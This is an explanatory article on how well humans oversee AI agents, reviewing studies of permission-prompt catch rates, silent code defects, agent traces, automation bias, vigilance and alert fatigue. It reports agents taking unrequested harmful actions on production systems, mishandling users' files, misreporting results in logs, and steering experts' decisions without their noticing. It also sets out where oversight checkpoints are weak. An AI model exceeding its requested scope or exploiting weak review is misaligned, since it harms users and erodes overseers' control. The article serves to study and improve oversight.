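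Some checking is still needed after the count is complete. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. Such samples can detect a change in the process, but they prevent few errors. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on the manufacturing consultant Michel Baudin's blog, describes a supplier with three defective parts in its last million. Inspecting 260 of the 1,000 parts that arrive each day raises the chance of a defect-free delivery only from 99.6% to 99.7%. Baudin advises treating a single defect from such a supplier as a sign that something has changed, and going back to inspecting every part until the supplier has fixed the problem.

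Papadakis applied Deming's criterion to several manufacturing cases and reports that in some of them, years of effort hadn't made it safe to stop full inspection, which remained necessary indefinitely.

### Losses that nobody can price

All these formulas need a figure for the cost of an error, and often nobody has one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list the assumption that costs are known and fixed as a limitation of their model, and Lijo doesn't measure downstream costs. Deming thought that no one could put a dollar value on an unhappy customer or the business lost as a result. He knew of a company that lowered its defect count by eliminating eight of its ten inspectors, but the defective products later came back with claims attached.

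Rearranging the formula shows that a check pays for itself when an error costs more than c_l/((1 − p) × d). For a $2 check, a 1% error rate and a 13.6% catch rate, that threshold is about $1,470. It is much easier to judge whether a mistaken refund costs more than $1,470 than to estimate its exact cost.

Lijo makes a similar calculation from a published experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Those who also received an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those who worked without AI, but only 60.0% of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5% without AI. The time saved was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of work.

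Rare, very large losses are a bigger problem because past records tend to leave them out. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cost $50 and the other costs $45,000, for an average of about $500. A deployer who has seen 50 errors has a 60% chance of never having seen the expensive kind. The recorded average is then $50, and at a 1% error rate a $2 check seems to prevent only 50 cents of damage. An average is also a poor guide if one error could bankrupt the company. Both are reasons for more review than past losses alone would justify, but the review still has to be careful, since a reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors would let through more than six in seven of the catastrophic ones.

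### Errors that other people pay for

The person who decides how much to check often doesn't bear the consequences of errors. In Lijo's example, suppose the reviewer loses only 60 of the 600 minutes that each missed error takes up downstream. The break-even error rate, q*, then rises from 0.85% to 10% for the reviewer. If the agent is wrong in 9% of drafts, the reviewer's best choice is to check nothing, and all of those errors reach somebody else.

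Whoever decides how much to check may have less at stake than others do, and so check too little. This can happen within a company. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who bears the effort of verifying and an institution that has more at stake in the result, so the amount of checking that suits the worker can be too little for the institution. It can also happen between a company and people outside it. If 1% of an agent's actions cause a $500 loss, and a customer bears $450 of each loss, a check that catches every error saves the deployer an average of $0.50 per action. A $2 check then costs the deployer four times what it saves, although it prevents an average of $5 in losses once the customer's share is counted.

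*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies will be increasingly tempted to skip checks, because more computing power and accumulated knowledge make automation cheaper while slow feedback and scarce experts make verification more expensive. Companies then deploy unverified work, and hidden risks build up. The argument is theoretical, and better checking tools could slow the trend. But wherever outsiders bear part of the loss, a deployer that minimises its own costs will review too little. Including everyone's losses in c_w would correct this, but a deployer may have little reason to do so unless a contract, a court or a regulator makes it pay for them.

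### Errors that come in groups

The formulas assume that errors are independent, but an agent that misunderstands an instruction may repeat the same mistake all day. For example, an agent might update customer records in batches of 300, with every record wrong in one batch out of 100 and every record right in the rest. The error rate per record is 1%, so if a check costs $2 and an error costs $500, the basic rule would have a perfect reviewer check all 300 records for $600. Checking one record before the batch takes effect would catch the same errors for $2. In this case the formula recommends far too much review, and the timing of the check matters more than the number of checks.

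Shared mistakes also make agreement between agents less reassuring. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate what happens when nine AI agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they all rely on the same bad evidence and are wrong much more often. If bad evidence makes each agent wrong 80% of the time, sending close votes to a checker and accepting unanimous ones leaves 7.93% of final answers wrong, compared with 9.06% for the same number of random checks. If it makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, checking close votes does worse than random checks (9.98% against 9.41%), because the agents now tend to agree on the wrong answer. In that case, choosing the votes where a check reduces error most, starting with the unanimous ones, leaves 6.73% wrong.

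This calculation assumes a checker who is wrong only 2% of the time, even when the agents have bad evidence. If the same bad evidence always misleads the checker, checking every case leaves 11.80% of answers wrong, slightly more than the 11.57% with no checking. A human reviewer who reads only the agent's own summary may have much the same problem. Access to different evidence helps in that case, since more checks of the same kind would repeat the mistake.

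### Reviewers who reject good work

A reviewer can also stop an action that was fine. If this happens to a share g of the good actions and each such false alarm costs c_f, a check pays only when

(1 − p) × d × c_w > c_l + p × g × c_f

The perfect reviewer in the earlier example gains $3 per check. If this person also rejects 5% of good actions, at a cost of $50 each in repeated work, the false alarms cost almost $2.50 per check and reduce the gain to about 50 cents. At 10%, the check loses money even though it catches every error. An agent that is right 99% of the time takes 99 good actions for every bad one, so even a small false alarm rate g matters.

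Reviewers may also introduce errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads figures from financial documents, therefore includes the error rate that remains after review, r. A check is then worth its cost only if p < 1 − r − c_l/c_w. For the $2 check, the $500 error and an agent that is right 99% of the time, r has to be below 0.6%. A reviewer who leaves 0.7% of the results wrong still improves the work, but the improvement is worth less than the check costs.

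A bad enough reviewer makes the work worse. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, a model passed its doubtful cases to a simulated reviewer. The model alone was right in 92.7% of all cases. With a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, overall accuracy rose to 93.6%, but with one who was right 90% of the time, it fell to 91.3%. To break even, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time, which was the model's own accuracy on the cases it passed on. False alarms and errors introduced by reviewers are reasons to review less than the basic formula gives, and to audit the reviewer's decisions as well as the agent's.

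## Do human reviewers catch an agent's mistakes?

Whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate, which researchers have only recently started to measure for people who review an agent's work. In the largest experiment, Anthropic found a catch rate of 13.6%.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered permission prompts while working in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

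Of the 1,053 testers, 143 stopped the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the AI reviewer in auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The software blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the software allowed. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Software blocked it | Software allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
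| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is barely more than the software stopped alone. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. So they helped least where a second reviewer would have been most useful, perhaps because some commands looked harmless to both. (With only six such cases, the 5% is a rough figure.)

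Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people. Fatigue is an obvious explanation for the drop, but some of the testers who saw the command late may have been clicking through prompts quickly from the start.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so the 5% is hard to interpret. Ordinary Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at a similar rate, then after 50 prompts they were hardly more likely to reject a dangerous command than a harmless one.

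Developers at work might catch more or fewer mistakes than these testers did. The testers had no code of their own at risk and didn't know the environment well. Someone who has maintained a database for three years would probably notice its name in a delete command. But the testers also had reasons to do better than a developer would, since they knew they were being watched and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while many damaging commands look ordinary.

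Anthropic chose the commands and the setting for the comparison. It also sells the software that did better, and published the comparison to explain why it was making that software the default. It describes the participants as professional testers, but as paid developers in the caption of its chart, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog. The difference matters because a tester who rarely uses a command line might approve a dangerous command out of ignorance rather than inattention. Willison, a programmer who often writes about the security of coding agents, accepts the main result and thinks it's obvious that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't keep a system safe.

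Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the agent took an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that did harm as serious as damage to a production system. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures show that people approve seriously harmful actions on their own projects, but they don't give a catch rate because they leave out every harmful action that a user successfully rejected.

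So 13.6% is a poor estimate for any particular engineer. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that the testers' lack of involvement probably doesn't explain all of it, and anyone who relies on permission prompts for safety should want evidence that their own reviewers do better.

### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

People may do better when they examine finished work than when they answer a permission prompt, which gets a few seconds of attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one with a visible defect.

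All the solutions went through automated checks. A visible defect made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The checks missed silent defects, which participants could find only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or running a suitable test. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants easily identified the visible defects. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, they fixed 28, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

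In the 75% task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, including refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero and the faulty code gives a different number.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got towards finding evidence of this kind:

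| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than the rules required, so laziness explains few of the failures. In 34 of the 43 failures, evidence of the defect never appeared on the participant's screen. Some participants had asked the agent to check its own code or to write the tests they ran. One explained that after the tests and the compulsory checks had passed, "I assumed the solution was correct."

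This is a problem for any calculation that measures review by time alone. In Lijo's model, a reviewer is equally likely to find an error in each minute of looking, but someone who reruns the same example for an hour has no chance of finding the refund bug. Participants did spend longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the others, but some of that difference must be the time spent making the repair.

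Participants were also usually confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking 0.93 points higher, on average, for the one they caught. A manager will therefore learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure, but it might be worth asking whether they checked more carefully than usual.

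### More explanation, about the same number of misses

Silent defects are hard to find partly because the participant sees only the finished code. An agent can also show a trace, a record of its steps and its reasons for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined whether traces help, in three studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

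In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could follow the agent's steps, screenshots and summaries, correct the agent, or take over. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. One task asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got to the right answer. Another participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, though the cart held two.

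Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the second study tried three kinds of summary and asked people to judge whether the agent's final answer was right. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written justification linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The tasks differed between the summaries, so these figures are only suggestive, but they fit the reasons participants gave. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. Someone reading a flowchart can easily see that the agent visited a sensible website and still overlook that it misread the page.

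For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant places in the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
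| Time when correctly rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper reports these differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The gain in accuracy was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the result is consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a large improvement. The increase in confidence among people who had accepted a wrong answer was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

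With 48 judgements per display, the gain from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct judgements. The paper's averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 of 24. The gain came from accepting two correct answers that they had rejected with the old display.

The new display made people more confident without making them better at finding errors, perhaps because it relied on the agent's own account. The researchers made the annotations by hand but followed that account, so a requirement the agent had wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick. The links helped people reach the evidence faster, but the agent had selected most of it. Participants also tended to check the parts where a right answer is easy to recognise, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. The accuracy figures may also have been close because participants could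 use the web freely, and many did the task again themselves. Few people would do that at work, since it removes most of the reason for having an agent.

### Two kinds of error, and fifty years of warnings would not be needed to find them

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put 80 students in a simulated cockpit and gave half of them a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users missed the event about 41% of the time (an error of omission), compared with about 3% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended a wrong action, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time (an error of commission), even though the instruments contradicted it.

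A reviewer who approves a dangerous command proposed by the agent makes an error of commission. Missing a silent defect is closer to an error of omission, because the checks passed and nothing else drew the reviewer's attention. The two errors need different remedies. A warning label on risky commands might reduce the first kind, but could increase the second if reviewers stop examining anything unlabeled.

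Medical imaging provides a clear case of professionals following wrong automated suggestions (errors of commission). In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%.

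Skilled reviewers can also miss problems that software fails to flag. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study of 50 professional mammography readers who worked with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software. A plausible reason is that the software often left those cancers unmarked, and readers who would otherwise have kept looking took the missing mark as reassurance.

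The average effect across studies is smaller than these examples suggest. *Automation Bias* (2012), a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, covered 74 studies, many of them from medicine. In the few whose results they could pool, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. At that rate, a doctor who would be wrong in 20 out of 100 cases without advice would be wrong in about 25 with wrong advice.

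A system's right advice may make up for its wrong advice. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite the analysis as showing that the combination is worse than "either alone", which is a common misreading.

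The most useful result for a deployer is that combining people with AI tended to improve on both when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This agrees with the break-even condition for reviewers who can introduce errors. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and in most of them people made a decision with AI advice. Stopping an agent's deletion is a different task, and an agent's reviewer can add a veto without changing anything else. The average of −0.23 is therefore weak evidence about any particular checkpoint, though it is a good reason not to assume that adding a person must help.

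### Experts and a coin flip

The tasks in these experiments all have right answers. But much of an expert's work is choosing between defensible options, and an agent can settle those choices without making a mistake a reviewer could catch. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*). Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) introduces the trial with the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

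The participants used Claude Code for about an hour to estimate whether an advisory programme helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending it. They faced four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option and was instructed to switch if the data clearly supported the other.

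Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier coin flips together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone who reviews only the final recommendation therefore sees it after the agent has largely shaped it.

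Few participants gave any sign of having noticed. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result with estate agents, whose valuations followed manipulated listing prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it.

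Some of this deference may be reasonable rather than automation bias, since taking a colleague's suggestion is sensible and saves time when two methods are equally good and you have no preference. In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the decisions. They knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. It is harder to excuse that participants who already had a view switched to the agent's view in 60% of the cases where it disagreed with them.

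The agent was also useful. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, reports that 55% of analyses had serious flaws without AI and 6% with it, and that AI cut the median time from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation that banned the agent would get more independent analyses, but on these figures many more of them would be seriously flawed.

Cornelißen reports that when the agent had no assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. One analyst who follows an agent's preference does little damage, but if ten teams use the same agent and then review each other's work, they may agree mainly because they all followed its preference.

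### When people do catch errors

Knowing the subject helps reviewers, at least when there is an error to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the radiologists showed the same pattern. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. A deployer choosing a reviewer should probably put knowledge of the database ahead of familiarity with the agent.

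In the causal inference trial, more research experience or education did not make participants less likely to follow the agent. That may be because the trial contained no errors for them to catch. Mitchell and colleagues add that experts tend to rely too much on AI when working slightly outside their own area, such as when an experienced developer uses a new programming language. The trial's participants were in a similar position because they were new to farm data.

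Reviewers should also catch more mistakes if they form a view before seeing the agent's answer, because people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that slowed people down, for example by having them decide for themselves before the AI's suggestion appeared. With these designs, people followed wrong suggestions less often than when they got the suggestion with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, which may be why vendors seldom build them.

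In the causal inference trial, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. When participants had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they kept it 40% of the time, so having a view gave some protection but not much. The trial didn't assign participants to form a view first, so those who did may have been more stubborn to begin with. Developers reviewing code could do something equivalent by writing down the expected results for two or three inputs before opening the agent's solution. A developer who has written "charge 50, refund 50, total 0" will find the refund bug in seconds.

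That example also shows the value of making verification easy. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking much easier than solving the maze, but didn't help when they took as much work as the maze itself. The new display for Magentic-UI also made checking easier, yet people still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers, so ease isn't enough. The difference may be that people can see whether a path through a maze crosses a wall, whereas a green tick only shows what the agent believed.

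A recent failure can make people more careful. Between the two rounds of *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks were aimed at the requirements, though they didn't check more often. Practice could explain part of the rise. Within a round, the effect of a visible failure may fade quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct solution came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

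### Catch rates that nobody has measured

No study seems to have measured how often experts catch an agent's mistakes in high-stakes systems that the experts run themselves. Each experiment differs from that situation in some way. Anthropic's testers had no stake in the code. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* worked on single functions, and one of them said these felt too unimportant for much effort. The causal inference trial had experts and a realistic task, but it used synthetic data and flipped coins to choose between acceptable options.

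The smaller studies also had an unrealistically high share of bad work. Two thirds of the coding agent's solutions contained a defect, and half of the browser agent's answers were wrong. A reviewer at work may see one serious error in several hundred actions, and people who rarely see errors tend to look for them less carefully. That difference probably inflated the 39% and the 13 out of 24. However, real stakes and familiar code help reviewers catch more errors, and only a direct measurement could show which effect is larger.

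There is also little evidence on false alarms. Only the studies of Magentic-UI report how often people rejected correct work, and in the final study they rejected 2 of 48 correct answers. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 14%. For an agent that is nearly always right, review could be worthwhile at the low end of that range and do more harm than good at the high end. The experiments also lasted only about an hour, while reviewers do the job for months.

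A deployer can get some of the missing evidence by planting harmless test errors among real requests, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its reviewers stop. About 100 planted errors are enough to estimate the catch rate to within 10 percentage points. At one per reviewer per week, a team of eight would need about three months.

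## Why does review get worse the more of it there is?

A team that plants a hundred test errors over three months learns its reviewers' average catch rate, but the rate can change a lot during that time. Psychologists have studied four things that can lower it: long stretches of monitoring, very rare errors, frequent false alarms, and skills that people no longer use. A developer who spends the day approving an agent's actions may face all four.

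### Attention over a long watch

In 1943, the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators kept missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. Observers spent two hours watching a pointer like a clock hand move in regular steps over a plain white background, looking for an occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book.

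Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology in *Advances in vigilance research*. In many later experiments, the full decline occurred within 20 to 35 minutes. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research, Mackworth found that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. A line in the approval window asking developers to read carefully would therefore probably achieve little.

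The cause is still in dispute. Observers may become less able to see the signal, or they may see it just as well but want to be surer before they report it. They may also stop looking for a while.

Whether the decline happens outside the laboratory matters more to a deployer, and the evidence on that is mixed. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies of real work among some 600 papers on the subject. They then analysed the decisions of 360 experts who had examined mammograms from more than a million women in England. The share of cancers the experts found did not detectably change over 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which is over two hours of work for most of them. They also got faster, from 74 seconds per case to 55, and recalled fewer healthy women for further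 tests. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists did find a small decline. Over the first 100 cases, cancer detections fell by about 5% and false alarms by 19%.

One reason radiologists hold up better than people watching a clock may be that they control their own pace. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments soon disappear, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The English readers could also choose when to rest. An approval request waits for an answer too, so a developer with one agent is in roughly the radiologist's position.

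That changes if requests arrive faster than the developer can comfortably read them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite a study of 22 airport baggage screeners who worked at their own pace. It found little decline at low or medium workloads but a decline at high ones.

### Errors that hardly ever come

In a simulated baggage-screening task, Wolfe and colleagues varied the share of images that contained a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

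This effect is well replicated. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that nothing was there (Hedges' g = −1.80, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect). Their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not reliably change. A reviewer affected this way could still explain why a command is dangerous if somebody pointed to it, but would need stronger evidence before objecting and might stop looking sooner.

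The effect's existence is more certain than its size. Small studies reported larger shifts, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The available data showed no advantage for professionals over novices.

Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances people get so used to answering that the target is absent that they press the key too early, which sounds a lot like clicking "approve" by reflex. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead blame wandering attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

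Review may get especially bad when people approve an agent's actions. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. A developer gets similar feedback, because nearly every approved command runs without visible harm, which seems to confirm that the approval was right.

If the laboratory figures carried over, reviewers would miss a larger share of errors as agents improved. Suppose an agent goes from being wrong half the time to being wrong 1% of the time, and its reviewer's miss rate rises from 7% to 30%. Out of 1,000 actions, the number of errors that get through still falls, from 35 to 3, but the reviewer now catches 7 errors instead of 465. Errors are 50 times rarer, but the number caught per check has fallen by a factor of about 66. A deployer who assumes a constant catch rate will therefore overestimate the value of reviewing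 a good agent.

Mammography shows that people can still do well when targets are rare. In the English data, screening found cancer in only 0.82% of women, but those cases made up 81% of all the cancers found at screening or in the next three years. Individual readers recalled about 4% of women, close to the 3% of permission requests that Claude Code users reject. So reviewers can flag very few cases and still catch most of what matters. But these readers were specialists who each examined at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, and two of them looked at every case. Few deployers could arrange that for permission prompts.

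Simpler remedies have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but it also increased false alarms.

### Warnings that are usually wrong

Unlike a mammogram, a permission prompt is a kind of warning. Hospitals have long experience with such warnings because their prescribing systems alert doctors to possible drug interactions, allergies and wrong doses. The review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts.

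Doctors dismiss most alerts, but it's hard to say how much of this is due to fatigue, since many alerts don't matter for the patient in question and doctors are right to dismiss them. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is ambiguous for the same reason.

Better evidence comes from comparing how the same kind of warning fares when there are more or fewer of them. Ancker and colleagues (2017) did this for reminders to primary care clinicians, in a study of alert fatigue in the journal *BMC Medical Informatics and Decision Making*. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept one. They were also about 10% less likely for every five-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. Newly introduced reminders, however, did not lose their effect over time. That suggests that clinicians were reacting to the load at that moment rather than slowly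 going numb, so cutting the load might help quickly. (The study was observational, and a patient who triggers six reminders may simply have more urgent problems than any of them.)

A coding agent that asks before each of nine test runs creates both conditions because its requests are numerous and repetitive. A developer can also turn the warnings off, which a hospital doctor usually can't do.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that mishandled files or had a flaw that would let them. User review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. Some reports involved both. Zhong and colleagues think users turn prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session.

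The 31 uninformative prompts are a separate problem from fatigue. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving whatever that script contains. In another example, the agent asked permission to run a dense chain of shell commands just to replace one word in a file. A well-rested expert could work out the shell commands with some effort, but could not judge the "setup.py" request without opening the script.

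These counts don't measure how often review fails, because nobody files a report when a prompt works. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe only a weakness, with no demonstrated harm. The reports also don't establish why someone chose auto-approve; the person may have been impatient from the first day. They probably undercount careless approvals, since a user who clicked "yes" without reading has little reason to say so in public. Still, if fatigue explains many of the 80 cases, too many prompts can lead people to stop reviewing altogether, which is worse than reviewing badly.

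### Skills that people stop using

A lighter workload may be enough to restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it won't restore a lost skill. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes this loss of skill in industrial control rooms. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to step in when it fails. Operators stay skilled by doing that work, so they are out of practice when they have to step in, and the situation is then likely to be unusual and difficult.

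*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the first direct evidence of deskilling from AI. Four Polish centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

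That is a large drop, but the study didn't assign doctors to use AI or not, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. Three months seems short for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point something out, and that habit might disappear faster than a lost skill would return.

Bainbridge's reasoning is widely accepted, but the evidence that AI causes lasting skill loss is recent and thin. For coding agents, it is mostly developers' self-reports. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers who oversee agents grow distant from the code and then struggle to find and fix even simple problems.

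### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers tire, a deployer has to decide which requests deserve their attention while it lasts. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this into a simple model. Software gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, lets those with low scores through and escalates the rest to a person, who answers them in order. The person's reliability at review number ℓ is the chance that they stop the action if it is dangerous:

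r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before tiring. With C = 25, reliability is 100% for the first 25 reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review, reaching 50% at the 50th and a floor of 20% at the 65th.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions. If the software escalates them all, the person does 25 reviews perfectly and gets steadily worse over the next 39. For the last 61, they stop only one dangerous action in five. Escalating fewer actions avoids some of these nearly useless reviews, but then some dangerous actions go through without anyone seeing them. The safest balance depends on C:

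| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

So for a person with C = 25, asking about 80 actions is safer than asking about all 125.

This result depends on a decline in reviewer performance that Turan openly assumed rather than measured. If reviewers performed like the English mammogram readers, whose detection held steady over 200 cases, the safest policy in the same model would be to escalate everything. The formula also has no term for rest, and it assumes that reviewers start out perfect. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did get worse within a session, but they started at only about 17% and fell to about 5%.

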